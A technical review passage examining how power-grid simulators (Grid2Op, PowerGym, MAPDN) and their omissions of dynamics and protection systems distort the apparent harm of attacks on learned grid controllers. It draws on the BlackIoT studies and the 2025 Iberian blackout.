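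Other choices make the task harder than usual. The solar systems in MAPDN have a rated output of 2.5 or 4 times the rated load, depending on the network. A feeder with less solar power would have smaller voltage swings, and its inverters could do less damage. In PowerGym, users can multiply all loads by a fixed factor. Fan and colleagues found more voltage violations on the 123-bus feeder when they multiplied the loads by 2.5. An attack study should report the loading it used, because a false reading that is harmless at one load level may cause violations at another.

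### How large a real model is

*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the model of ISO New England, the region's transmission grid operator. The full model has about 21,000 buses, nearly 180 times as many as the IEEE 118-bus network, as well as about 24,000 branches and 19,000 circuit breakers.

This exaggerates the difference, because most of those buses are points that closed breakers join together. Merging them left Shi and colleagues with about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches, or ten times as many buses as the 118-bus network. This is probably the fairer comparison for voltage control. But controllers in Grid2Op also rearrange substations, which on a real grid means operating breakers, so the details that Shi and colleagues merged are part of the problem those controllers have to solve.

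Small networks tend to exaggerate the effect of a single outage. The 14-bus network has 20 lines, so an attacker who disconnects one removes 5% of them. Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, compared outages on a 39-bus network and a 2,383-bus model of the Polish grid. The smaller network took more computation to solve, which they attribute to some outages having a greater impact and causing more oscillations there. But failures can't spread as far on a small network, and an attacker has fewer combinations of lines or readings to try, so size alone doesn't tell us whether the simulated effect is too large or too small.

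### What a power flow calculation omits

A power flow calculation has to balance two kinds of power at every bus: real power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors and capacitors. Reactive power does no useful work on average, but it has a strong effect on voltage. For each bus i, the standard equations are

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

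Qᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the real and reactive power that enter the network at bus i, Vᵢ is the voltage there, and θᵢⱼ is the difference in phase angle between buses i and j. The numbers Gᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ describe the lines and transformers. A solver searches for voltages and angles that satisfy all the equations at once. Usually one bus is set to supply whatever power is missing, so generation matches demand in every solution.

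Time does not appear in these equations, so a quasi-static simulation solves them again at each step. It may carry some information forward, as PowerGym does with the charge in its batteries, but Gao and Yu treat every half hour as an independent calculation. Schneider and colleagues point out that a full time-series study also has to track details such as how long ago a voltage regulator last moved, because regulators wait before moving again.

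A dynamic simulation adds equations for how the equipment changes from one moment to the next. Song and colleagues write them as

dx/dt = f(t, x, y, z)

0 = g(t, x, y, z)

Here x contains quantities that take time to change, such as the speed of a generator's rotor, y contains voltages and other quantities that adjust immediately, and z indicates which devices are switched on or off. A quasi-static simulation solves only the second line, which includes the power flow equations, and assumes that everything in x has already settled.

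Leaving out the first line removes inertia, the tendency of heavy rotors to keep spinning, which slows any change in frequency. It also removes the governors that adjust generator output, the regulators that hold generator voltage, the stabilisers that damp oscillations in rotor speed, and the fast controls inside solar and battery inverters. Without these, the simulation can't show oscillations between groups of generators. It also can't follow a voltage collapse, in which falling voltage makes the lines need more reactive power than the generators can supply, and the voltage falls further. A power flow solver may find no solution then, but it doesn't show how the collapse developed or whether anything could have stopped it.

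A solver's failure to find a solution isn't always good evidence of a collapse either. Song and colleagues disconnected the same two lines on a 9-bus network under different assumptions about how demand responds to voltage. When they assumed that customers draw constant power however low the voltage falls, the solver found no solution for part of the network, and their simulator marked that part as blacked out. Such failures were much less common when they let demand fall with the voltage, although they note that this is inaccurate for many kinds of load. Whether an attack study reports a blackout could therefore depend on an assumption unrelated to the controller.

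*Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Dai, Preece and Panteli, 2022) argues that steady-state models are becoming less reliable for cascading failures because they assume that the grid remains stable between one failure and the next. Wind and solar plants connect through power electronics and add no inertia unless their designers build in a substitute. As these plants replace conventional generators, frequency swings become larger and faster, and the assumption no longer holds.

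The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how much can happen between two time steps. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) dates the first major loss of generation, 355 MW near Granada, to 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later, as high voltage spread through the south-west. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe and its frequency was falling. Two seconds later, its last AC connections to France and Morocco had disconnected.

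The grid separated 24 seconds after the first of these losses. Those 24 seconds are much shorter than a five-minute step in Grid2Op, a three-minute step in MAPDN or an hourly step in PowerGym. The blackout happened without an attack. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes it to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power. Human operators couldn't keep up either. In Spain, they manually connect the reactors that lower voltage, and about 42% of the reactors' capacity was still unused when the cascade began.

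If an attack pushed a real grid into a cascade like this, a quasi-static simulation would probably understate the harm. But the simulation can also overstate the harm because it leaves out fast controls. A generator's voltage regulator may correct a disturbance within seconds, while the simulator leaves it in place until the next step.

Dai and colleagues name computing time and missing data as the greatest barriers to dynamic simulation. The 14- and 118-bus files are power flow cases, so anyone simulating dynamics on them has to find or invent the inertia and control settings. Some other test cases include such data, such as the IEEE 39-bus network and the synthetic Illinois and Texas grids. Invented settings may make a simulation look more realistic without making it more accurate. Dai and colleagues explain that engineers have to tune the model to measurements of actual events to reproduce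 a real blackout.

Learned controllers can at least be trained this way. In *Machine Learning Based Preventive and Corrective Control to Prevent Cascading Failures*, Vittal and Wang (2022) connected a commercial dynamic simulator to a learned controller that adjusts generator voltage settings. They tested sudden increases of 230 and 280 megavars in reactive demand on the synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid. The controller quickly restored the voltage, which would have slowly declined under conventional generator control alone. They did not test false readings, but researchers studying attacks could use a similar set-up.

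### A frequency fall inside one time step

A short calculation shows how quickly frequency can move. When generation is less than demand, the spinning rotors supply the difference from their stored energy and slow down. The initial rate of change is

df/dt = −f₀ ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and E is the energy stored in the rotors. The factor of 2 appears because that energy is proportional to the square of the speed.

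Suppose a 50 Hz grid suddenly loses 2 GW of generation, about as much as the three Spanish losses combined, and its remaining rotors store 100 GW-seconds of energy. Frequency starts to fall at 50 × 2 / (2 × 100) = 0.5 Hz per second. Without any response, it would reach 49 Hz in about two seconds and 48 Hz in about four, at which point the whole grid would probably collapse. With half the stored energy, the frequency would fall twice as fast.

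On a real grid, governors and load shedding would act within those seconds, and the outcome would depend on whether they acted fast enough. A simulator with five-minute steps doesn't model these responses. At its next step, an ordinary power flow calculation would assign the missing 2 GW to other generators and show the grid in balance at its nominal frequency. It might show some overloaded lines, but not the drop in frequency, which is the most dangerous part of the event.

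In the Spanish case, by contrast, the peninsula was still connected to the rest of Europe while the generators were disconnecting, so it could draw on far more stored energy than its own. The cascade began with high voltage instead of low frequency, so a model that tracked only frequency would not have shown the cause.

This is a limitation of many frequency control studies. They do follow frequency from moment to moment, often with a linear model such as

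(2E / f₀) d(Δf)/dt = ΔP_gen − ΔP_load − D Δf

where Δf is the deviation in frequency, ΔP_gen and ΔP_load are the changes in generation and demand, and D describes how demand itself falls with frequency. In a linear model, an attack that is twice as strong causes exactly twice the deviation. Real governors have limits on how fast and how far they can raise a generator's output, and Song and colleagues include both limits in their dynamic simulator. A purely linear model has neither, so its generators respond too well to a large disturbance.

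The simplest models also give each area a single frequency and leave out voltages and individual lines. They therefore can't show a line overloading as power flows in from a neighbouring area, or generators within the same area swinging against each other. These omissions matter little for small random errors in a frequency reading. For a strong attack, the model will tend to understate the harm, unless it also leaves out the load shedding that would have limited the fall in frequency.

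### What the simulators' documentation admits

Most of the benchmarks come with fairly open descriptions of their limits. According to its documentation, Grid2Op focuses on controls that a person could carry out, at a rate of about one a minute, and is not meant to simulate the faster controls that are automatic today. A separate program, called the backend, does the grid calculations. Users can choose a fast approximate backend or a more accurate one, so two papers that both report results from Grid2Op may have used different physics. Whichever backend a paper used, Grid2Op comes with a warning that nobody has tested it in production.

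Grid2Op's *Elements modeled in this environment and their main properties* adds that a controller can't upset the balance between generation and demand. If it raises some generators' output, the output of others must fall by the same amount, and no generator can change faster than its limit allows. If the controller requests something impossible, the simulator carries out the closest possible change. On at least one competition network, lines to neighbouring grids appear as loads.

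Developers built lightsim2grid, a backend for Grid2Op, mainly for speed. Its *Disclaimer* recommends other programs for serious power flow analysis and lists several limitations. lightsim2grid calculates only steady states and does not enforce limits on the reactive power of generators. While solving for a steady state, it does not change the settings of transformers or of shunts, the capacitors and reactors that adjust voltage. It also does not model converters between AC and DC lines.

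The missing reactive power limits are probably the most serious of these for a study of voltage. Suppose a generator can supply 100 megavars, but holding the voltage at 1.00 p.u. would take 150. On a real grid the voltage would fall, but in lightsim2grid the generator would supply 150 and the voltage would stay at 1.00. The limits also matter when the voltage is too high and generators need to absorb reactive power. Generators in Spain did not absorb enough, but in a simulation where each could absorb any amount, the voltage might well have looked manageable.

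A simulation with fixed transformer settings could overstate or understate the harm from a bad action. Many real transformers adjust their settings automatically to bring the voltage back to normal, which would undo some of the harm. But when a transmission grid is short of reactive power, these adjustments can make things worse, because restoring customers' voltage also restores their demand and adds to the strain on the lines.

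In PowerGym, a bad setting stays in place for an hour by default, while on a real feeder a local device or an operator might correct it sooner. PowerGym also has no collapse state, so every simulated day runs to the end however low the voltage falls. MAPDN treats the connection to the main grid as a constant-voltage source with unlimited power. Its inverters reach their new output immediately, so they can't start to oscillate by reacting to each other. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues also capped each inverter at 60% or 80% of its available reactive power as a safety measure, which limits how large an error a misled policy can make.

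The table gives the most likely effect of each simplification on how harmful an attack appears.

| Simulator | Simplification | Effect on apparent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Grid2Op | Controller can't unbalance generation and demand | Understates it if a real controller could |
| Grid2Op | Neighbouring grids appear as loads | Overstates it if neighbours would help, understates it if failures would spread to them |
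| lightsim2grid | No limits on generators' reactive power | Understates it |
| lightsim2grid | Fixed transformer and shunt settings | Usually overstates it, but can hide a voltage collapse |
| lightsim2grid | No AC/DC converters | Either, depending on how the converters would respond |
| PowerGym | Actions last an hour | Overstates how long a bad voltage lasts |
| PowerGym | No state counts as a collapse | Understates the worst cases |
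| MAPDN | Main grid has constant voltage and unlimited power | Understates effects beyond the feeder |
| MAPDN | Inverters respond instantly | Understates it if they would oscillate |
| MAPDN | Cap on inverters' reactive power | Understates it if a real controller has no such cap |

These effects don't necessarily cancel out. A simulated attack on voltage readings in PowerGym might overstate how long customers spend at 1.07 p.u. and still miss a rarer, much worse outcome. It is better to ask which simplifications affect the particular harm a paper reports than to count how many overstate the danger and how many understate it.

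### Errors in the grid model are not attacks

Shi and colleagues come closer than most to testing whether a learned controller can cope with a realistic grid. Several of them work at ISO New England, and they based their questions on system operators' concerns. One concern is that a utility's model of its own grid is never quite right, so a controller trained on that model may have learned to run a slightly different grid.

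To test this, they put errors into the line impedances, which determine how much the voltage changes along each line. They trained voltage controllers on four versions of the 14-bus network and the synthetic 200-bus Illinois grid. One version was accurate, two had an error on a single line (8% in one and 20% in the other), and the fourth had random errors of up to ±20% on every line. They then tested all the controllers on the accurate grid. Each validation used 10,000 training episodes and 5,000 test episodes.

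The errors made little difference. On the Illinois grid, the controllers quickly corrected voltage violations, generally with a single action, even after training on a flawed model. When Shi and colleagues also rewarded the controllers for reducing power losses, the errors affected the losses somewhat, but the controllers still kept voltages within limits.

Shi and colleagues used the reduced ISO New England model for a different test, with one or two lines or other elements out of service. They trained a controller on 20 selected outages and tested it on 10 new ones in 5,000 scenarios. It fixed the voltage with one action in every case, which is encouraging because it had not trained on these outages. But in some of the earlier runs on the same model, the outage removed the voltage violation before the controller acted, so not every scenario was a demanding test. They report no tests with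 impedance errors on the New England model, so they never combined outages and impedance errors on the most realistic grid.

In the impedance tests, the errors were in the model that the controllers trained on. During testing, the controllers received accurate voltages from an accurate grid, so the results don't show that learned controllers can resist false measurements. Nobody chose the errors to do harm, and they did not change in response to the controller's actions, whereas an attacker's false readings could.

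Percentage errors in line impedance aren't comparable to percentage errors in voltage readings. If the voltage drops by 0.02 p.u. along a line, a 20% error in the line's impedance changes that drop by only about 0.004 p.u. at the same current. A falsified voltage reading could be off by 0.04 p.u. In Chen and colleagues' voltage experiments, changing the inputs by about 5% was enough to cut the rewards of learned controllers severely.

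Shi and colleagues' controller may also have tolerated impedance errors on the 14-bus network because it hardly needed its readings. Thayer and Overbye's controller used two fixed actions to handle every case that had no outages, and something similar may have happened here. This is only a possibility, because Shi and colleagues varied the loads and generation in their own way, and it is less likely to explain the results on the larger grids.

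Every result comes from a simulation, although the title refers to real-world power systems. Shi and colleagues conclude that the controllers are suitable for managing real grids, which is more than their tests show. An accurate model of New England's network is a better setting than a network from 1962, but in each episode the controller still starts from a grid condition and has to find voltage settings that satisfy the power flow equations. The tests don't show what would happen in the seconds after the controller changed those settings.

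### When a steady-state model is enough

None of this means that every attack study needs a dynamic simulation. A steady-state model is adequate when the grid settles long before the harm occurs, and slow thermal congestion is the best example. Song and colleagues describe the heating of a line by

dT/dt = rF² − kT

where T is how much hotter the line is than its surroundings, F is the current, and r and k are constants for that line. In their simulator, when the current jumps from a line's normal rating to its highest emergency rating, the line takes a minute to get hot enough to trip. Line temperatures change so much more slowly than generator speeds that Song and colleagues calculate them separately from the other differential equations.

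If false readings lead a controller to overload a line by 5%, and voltages elsewhere are well within limits, a power flow calculation will probably give a good estimate of the overload. The operators would have some time to respond. A much larger overload might trip the line well before a simulator with five-minute time steps reaches its next step. The simulator would then need shorter steps or a separate rule for disconnecting the line.

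Steady-state models are often reasonable for voltage control on a distribution feeder too. Schneider and colleagues note that the transmission system maintains the frequency of a feeder connected to it, so a study of one feeder can usually leave frequency out. If the harm is an hour of high voltage, it doesn't matter much how the voltage behaved during the first second. This changes if the attack makes many inverters act at once, or if the feeder is running on its own as a microgrid.

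Steady-state models can also be good enough for the first part of an event but unreliable for the rest. Song and colleagues found that their dynamic simulator and a simple steady-state model tended to agree about the early stages of a cascade but gave substantially different results later. That steady-state model ignored voltage and reactive power, so a simulator that solves the full equations might agree with the dynamic one for longer. Still, in Pan and colleagues' example of a lost line between two substations, the overload one step later is much more believable than the blackout more than half an hour of simulated time after the attack.

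## Check which protection systems the simulation includes

Protection systems can stop a disturbance, but they can also spread it, because each line, generator or customer they disconnect changes the conditions for everything still connected. In the closest precedent for this check, a simulated attack through household appliances looked much less harmful once other researchers modelled protection. But in the 2025 Iberian blackout, the failure spread mainly through automatic disconnections.

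### What each device measures and does

An overcurrent relay measures the current in a line and disconnects the line if the current stays too high for too long. The delay is shorter when the current is larger. Many relays also have a second, much higher setting at which they disconnect the line immediately.

A distance relay divides the voltage at one end of a line by the current, and disconnects the line when the ratio falls below a set threshold. In a short circuit, the voltage falls and the current surges, so the ratio drops, and it drops further the closer the fault is. But a heavy load can lower the ratio as much as a distant fault does. If the voltage falls to 85% of normal while the current doubles, the ratio falls to about 43% of normal without any short circuit. Distance relays helped spread the 2003 blackout in North America by disconnecting heavily loaded lines that had no fault.

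Under-frequency load shedding disconnects customers to bring demand closer to what the remaining generators can supply. Under-voltage load shedding disconnects them when voltage stays low, to prevent a voltage collapse. *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Cotilla-Sanchez, 2024) simulates relays with thresholds of 98.5% of nominal frequency (59.1 hertz on a North American grid) and 0.87 p.u. voltage. Load shedding causes a small outage on purpose to avoid a larger one, so it will score badly in a study that counts any lost customer as a failure, even when it prevents the larger outage.

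Generators have their own protection, which disconnects them when the frequency or voltage could damage them. This may happen when the grid needs them most. According to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025), most solar and wind plants on Spain's 400 kV network disconnect after about a second at a voltage of 1.11 p.u., and most plants disconnect after about 0.2 seconds at 1.2 p.u.

### Grid2Op's rules for overloaded lines

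Grid2Op emulates overcurrent protection by disconnecting a line if it stays overloaded for longer than a set number of steps, or immediately if the flow exceeds a much higher threshold. These rules are meant for backends that calculate only steady states. According to the documentation, they may be unnecessary and less realistic with a simulator that follows events continuously.

Grid2Op has no voltage protection, although its developers hope to add some. It also ends a run when any load or generator loses its connection, so it can't show load shedding that saves the rest of the grid.

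Suppose the settings are three steps and twice the line's limit. With five-minute steps, a moderate overload then disconnects the line after about 15 minutes. A real relay's delay depends on the size of the overload. A common "standard inverse" curve is

t = 0.14 T / [(I / Iₛ)^0.02 − 1]

Here t is the delay in seconds, I is the current, Iₛ is the current above which the relay starts timing, and T is a setting that multiplies the delay. The examples below use T = 1.

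The choice of Iₛ matters even more than the curve. NERC's relay loadability standard, PRC-023, is meant to stop relays from disconnecting overloaded lines that operators could still relieve. Under its best-known option, a relay must not operate at currents up to 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for a duration close to four hours.

Suppose a line carries 120% of its limit. A relay that started timing at 100% would disconnect it after 0.14 / (1.2^0.02 − 1) ≈ 38 seconds. A relay that started at 150% would never disconnect it, and operators would have time to reduce the flow. Grid2Op disconnects it after about 15 minutes. This could also happen on a real grid, because a hot line may sag into a tree or operators may decide to switch it off. But it would depend on the weather and the line, and many lines would stay in service.

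When a line is at 210%, the current is 1.4 times the starting value of a relay that starts at 150%, so the relay disconnects the line after 0.14 / (1.4^0.02 − 1) ≈ 21 seconds. Grid2Op disconnects it at once. The difference hardly matters in a simulation with five-minute steps, because the controller has no chance to act in either case.

The error is probably largest in between. At 180%, the same relay would trip after 38 seconds, but Grid2Op gives the controller about 15 minutes to fix the overload.

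| Line loading | Grid2Op, three steps and twice the limit | Relay that starts timing at 100% | Relay that starts timing at 150% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120% | About 15 minutes | 38 seconds | No trip |
| 180% | About 15 minutes | 12 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 210% | At once | 9 seconds | 21 seconds |

Compared with a relay that follows the 150% rule, Grid2Op disconnects lines too readily under small overloads and keeps them in service too long under large ones. In Pan and colleagues' example, the attacker disconnected a line and the controller let another one overload a step later. A relay would probably have left that second line in service if it was at 120% of its limit, but at 180% the cascade could have started within a minute. Attack studies should therefore report how far lines exceeded their limits, as well as how many were overloaded.

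Changing the number of steps can't fix this, because any fixed number treats loadings of 120% and 180% alike. A delay that depends on the loading would be better, with time steps short enough to apply it. The simulation would still lack some protection. Cotilla-Sanchez notes that a quasi-static simulator can implement only the overload mechanism, one of three relay mechanisms in the 2012 version of PRC-023. The other two need at least some dynamic modelling.

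### Blackouts from household appliances

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker who had taken over large numbers of internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switched them all on or off at the same time. The attacker needs no access to a utility's computers and no detailed knowledge of the grid. The attack involves no learned controller, but it raises the same question about simulated damage.

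Soltan and colleagues studied frequency problems and line overloads on separate grid models. For frequency, they used a small model named after the Western System Coordinating Council, which once coordinated the grid in the western United States. A 30% rise in demand tripped every generator. They estimated that an attacker would need about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters to cause that rise. For overloads, they used a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008. A 1% rise in demand led to 263 line failures and cut off 86% of the load. That attack would take about 210,000 air conditioners, equal to 1.5% of the number of Polish households.

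The two results apply to grids of very different sizes. Soltan and colleagues assume that an air conditioner draws 1 kW, so 90,000 of them add 90 MW. If that is 30% of demand, total demand on the small model is about 300 MW. In Poland, 210 MW was 1% of demand, so a 30% rise would have taken more than six million air conditioners. The frequency result is therefore a poor guide to how many appliances an attacker would need on a national grid.

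Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, studied the same question with protection systems included. They used a model of a real regional grid in North America with more than 5,000 buses. For each attack, they ran a dynamic simulation of the generators and the grid's frequency, including load shedding and generator trips. If the grid settled, they ran a power flow calculation to get the voltages and line flows, then used manufacturers' curves to work out when each overcurrent and voltage relay would trip.

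The attack conditions from the earlier work caused no blackout on this grid. Huang and colleagues then designed stronger attacks, including some that switched demand up and down to weaken the grid first. For the most powerful attacks, they assumed the attacker controlled more than eight million air conditioners. These attacks could split the grid into three or more islands or force some load shedding. The islands would keep running but be more vulnerable to any further failure. Huang and colleagues concluded that a blackout of the whole grid would be very difficult to cause.

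Protection explains at least part of the difference. On a simplified model from earlier work, Huang and colleagues found that a power flow calculation alone indicated a blackout. When they also tracked the frequency, load shedding started before the generators tripped and prevented the blackout. They also criticise earlier models that appear to remove equipment immediately after any overload. Such a model would instantly trip a line at 120% of its rating, when the real line might not trip at all, and in a cascade the error repeats at every overloaded line.

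However, Huang and colleagues' main results come from a different grid as well as a different model of protection. A large grid that operators keep secure against the loss of any single element should withstand more than a tiny test network, so protection may not fully explain the difference in results. The clearest test would be to run the same attack on the same grid with and without protection.

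At least two papers have followed up on the original study. One of them, *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, is by the same team and looks for generator settings that would prevent such attacks from overloading any line. It also considers lines that can tolerate an overload for a while, and develops a way to check in advance whether changes in generation could clear the overload quickly. This covers part of the point about relay delays, but the paper is about defences.

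The other follow-up, *MaDIoT 2.0*, is less reassuring. Shekari, Cardenas (who also worked on the 2019 study) and Beyah re-examined the idea that existing protection prevents large-scale harm. They found that an attacker who knows more about the grid, and chooses when and where to switch the appliances, can do more damage than one who ignores the grid's condition.

So protection greatly reduced the harm from the original attacks, but it may not do so against an attacker who adapts to it. This also applies to learned attackers in Grid2Op. If researchers add better protection and reuse an old attacker, the attack may fail only because the attacker trained on a grid without it. They should also retrain the attacker with the protection in place.

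### The Iberian blackout, second by second

On 28 April 2025, protection systems disconnected generators that were holding the voltage down. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, which caused more disconnections.

The grid had little margin for this. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), a summary of the official final report. But generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so some plants could disconnect at the top of the allowed range.

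Renewable plants also ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant halved its output, it also halved its absorption, which pushed the voltage up. Conventional generators were supposed to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, but several large ones often did less than the rules required.

Two episodes of oscillations between 12:03 and 12:22 indirectly made things worse. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by cutting exports and switching lines into service, but these measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise it. The operators had also disconnected some reactors when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and did not reconnect them all in time.

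The sequence below uses figures from the panel and from *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish transmission operator Red Eléctrica's own report.

| Time | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and some small plants disconnect | Less absorption of reactive power, so voltage rises |
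| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off 355 MW | The grid loses 165 megavars of absorption, and the local voltage rises from about 418 to 424 kV |
| 12:33:16.5 | Plants near Badajoz trip: 582 MW, then 145 MW about a third of a second later | Voltage rises again |
| 12:33:17.4 to 12:33:18.0 | Solar and wind plants in five provinces trip | Voltage passes 435 kV, and the total loss exceeds 2.5 GW |
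| 12:33:19.6 | Imports from France peak at 3.8 GW | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20.5 | The connection to Morocco trips on low frequency | Spain loses another 314 MW of imports |
| 12:33:21.5 | The AC lines to France trip | The peninsula has to balance its own generation and demand |
| 12:33:24.0 | The DC link to France trips | The Iberian grid collapses |

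Where a protection device measures the voltage can determine whether it trips, as in the first big trip, near Granada. A transformer there connected a 220 kV network of solar and wind plants to the 400 kV grid. Its over-voltage protection acted on the 220 kV side, while the 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, well within limits. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer's tap changer, which adjusts the ratio between the two sides, did not keep up as the voltage rose. A simulation that represented the plants as one generator on the 400 kV network would show no reason for them to disconnect.

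Red Eléctrica calls several of the trips inappropriate and argues that protection on its own transmission network worked correctly. It operated the grid, so its view of who was at fault deserves some caution. But the official panel, whose leaders came from two operators that the blackout did not affect, also found problems at the plants. ENTSO-E reports that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some plants had thresholds below the required limits, and some tripped without delay.

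Other trips were harder to explain. When the panel published its factual report in October 2025, it did not know why the plants near Badajoz had tripped or what had caused most of the trips in the next second, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025). The amount of generation lost in those later trips is also uncertain. Red Eléctrica puts it at 834 MW and the panel's final account puts it at 928 MW, but the fall in frequency suggests a loss of more than 1,100 MW.

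Load shedding then worked as designed, but it was designed to correct low frequency, not high voltage. At 49.5 hertz it disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric storage plants, and at 49.3 hertz another 588 MW. Industrial and other customers followed from 49 hertz. Load shedding had saved the grid in Huang and colleagues' simulation. Here it helped bring demand closer to generation, but removing demand also raises the voltage, so it made further over-voltage trips more likely. Meanwhile, the DC link kept exporting 1,000 MW to France because its operators had set it to constant power.

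The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe.

Suppose a simulation has steps at 12:30 and 12:35. At 12:30, by Red Eléctrica's account, voltage and frequency were within their limits. By 12:35, the grid had been down for more than 90 seconds. Without over-voltage trips, the simulated plants would have stayed connected and kept absorbing reactive power, so the simulation might have shown a rather high voltage and no blackout. Grid2Op's overload rules wouldn't have helped, because the trouble came partly from lines that carried too little power.

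The high voltage was also brief. According to an extract from the panel's final report, posted online as *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), voltage in Spain was above 1.1 p.u. for 16 seconds. The European scale for classifying incidents counts a high voltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so by that measure Spain had no voltage violation, despite the blackout. A benchmark that averages voltages over an hour, or samples them every few minutes, could also miss a high voltage this short.

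The Spanish grid had many weaknesses at once, and most grids have more margin most of the time, so a misled controller might not easily cause such an event. But if an attack on a transmission voltage controller raises the voltage by several percent, a simulation without over-voltage trips can't show that the result is harmless.

### When protection reduces, increases or changes the damage

Adding protection should reduce the simulated damage when the main problem is a shortage of generation and disconnecting some customers would fix it. Examples include the frequency attacks of Soltan and colleagues and false readings that lead a frequency controller to cut generation. With protection, some customers would lose power, but the grid would not collapse. Realistic relay delays should also reduce the damage if the original model disconnects lines after any overload, because they give operators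 or the controller time to respond.

Adding protection systems to a simulation should increase the simulated damage when they disconnect equipment that was supporting the grid, as happened in Spain. The risk is greatest when the grid is already close to the relevant limits and many devices have similar settings, so that one device tripping pushes several others over their thresholds. A simulation in which generators never disconnect can't reproduce this. Replacing Grid2Op's rules with relay curves could also make an attack look worse if the attack loads lines to between 150% and 200% of their limits.

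An over-voltage trip can raise the voltage on one network and lower it on another. The Spanish plants were absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose when they tripped. On a distribution feeder with a lot of rooftop solar, the panels' output usually raises the voltage, so disconnecting them lowers it. If Chung and Zhang added over-voltage trips to their feeder, false readings might well cause fewer high voltages but disconnect some of the solar systems. Counting only voltage violations would leave out those disconnections and make protection look purely beneficial.

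Adding protection systems to a simulation sometimes changes how a failure spreads more than it changes the total damage. Cotilla-Sanchez compared two related simulators on a test network with 120 lines and transformers. The quasi-static simulator disconnected only overloaded lines, while the dynamic one also included distance relays, load shedding for low voltage and frequency, and generator trips. He simulated every possible loss of two lines and an equal number of random losses of three, 14,280 runs in total.

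To compare a cascade in the two simulators, he divided the number of later failures that occurred in both by the number that occurred in either. If lines A, B and C failed later in one simulator and A, B and D in the other, the agreement would be 2/4 = 0.5. The average over 103 cascades was only 0.27. Agreement was worse for more severe disturbances, averaging 0.56 when the cascade began with two lost lines and 0.17 when it began with three.

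The simulators' results agreed much better on which lines were critical. All ten lines that most often started cascades in the quasi-static simulator also ranked near the top in the dynamic one. The distributions of blackout sizes were similar for small blackouts but diverged for medium and large ones. The simulators also treat generators and voltage differently, so protection alone can't account for the disagreement. Still, these results suggest that in attack studies, a list of critical lines is more trustworthy than the exact path of a simulated blackout.

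The settings of the protection devices matter as well as which devices the simulation includes. A model of Spain's grid in which every plant followed the rules would have kept connected some plants that actually tripped, and would probably have understated the danger. Researchers rarely know the real settings, but they can simulate the same attack without protection, with every device set as the rules require, and with some devices set to trip too early. If only the last case ends in a blackout, the protection settings are at least part of the weakness, and a utility could reduce the risk by correcting them without changing the controller.

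## Check what the benchmark counts as an attack and as a failure

Reported numbers of attacks and failures depend on the benchmark's rules as well as on the simulated physics. In Grid2Op, an "attack" may be a random line outage, and a "failure" may be the loss of one small load. Most of these rules are reasonable for a competition, but they can make a controller look much weaker than it is, and one lets a controller avoid attacks without getting better at surviving them.

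### Grid2Op's opponent

According to an introductory Grid2Op notebook, an attack by the simulator's built-in attacker, called the opponent, has the same effect as an unplanned outage, which Grid2Op calls a hazard. A controller's score against the opponent is therefore evidence about how it copes with outages, whatever their cause.

According to Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling*, an unrestricted opponent would win too easily, for instance by disconnecting every line that supplies one load. The designers therefore restrict which lines it can attack, how often and for how long. In the robustness track of the 2020 competition, the opponent could attack 10 of the network's 59 lines, once a day for four hours. It attacked at random times and favoured lines carrying more than their usual load.

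A budget enforces the limit. The opponent gains a sixth of a unit at every five-minute step and uses one unit for each step of an attack. Over the 288 steps in a day, it gains 48 units, enough for 48 steps of attack, or four hours. If an attack would last too long or use more units than the opponent has, Grid2Op replaces it with no action.

With these settings, each of the ten lines fails about once every ten days on average, which is probably far more often than most real lines do. The test is harsh in that respect, but the opponent attacks only one line at a time and doesn't learn from the controller's behaviour. Its designers describe an ideal opponent that would always find the worst line to disconnect for a given controller, but they found this too hard to build and used simple rules instead. Marchesini and colleagues want future benchmarks to test the loss of every component in turn,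 or to use attackers tailored to the controller.

A bad result against the built-in opponent is therefore more informative than a good one. If random outages defeat a controller, a cleverer attacker with the same powers could probably do at least as well in the same simulator. But a controller that survives may still have a weakness that the random outages didn't expose.

### What ends an episode

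An episode is one run of a scenario, often a simulated week. Grid2Op ends it early if any load or generator loses its connection, the network splits into separate parts, or the power flow equations have no solution. The documentation calls the loss of a single load or generator a blackout, but on a real grid these events differ enormously in size.

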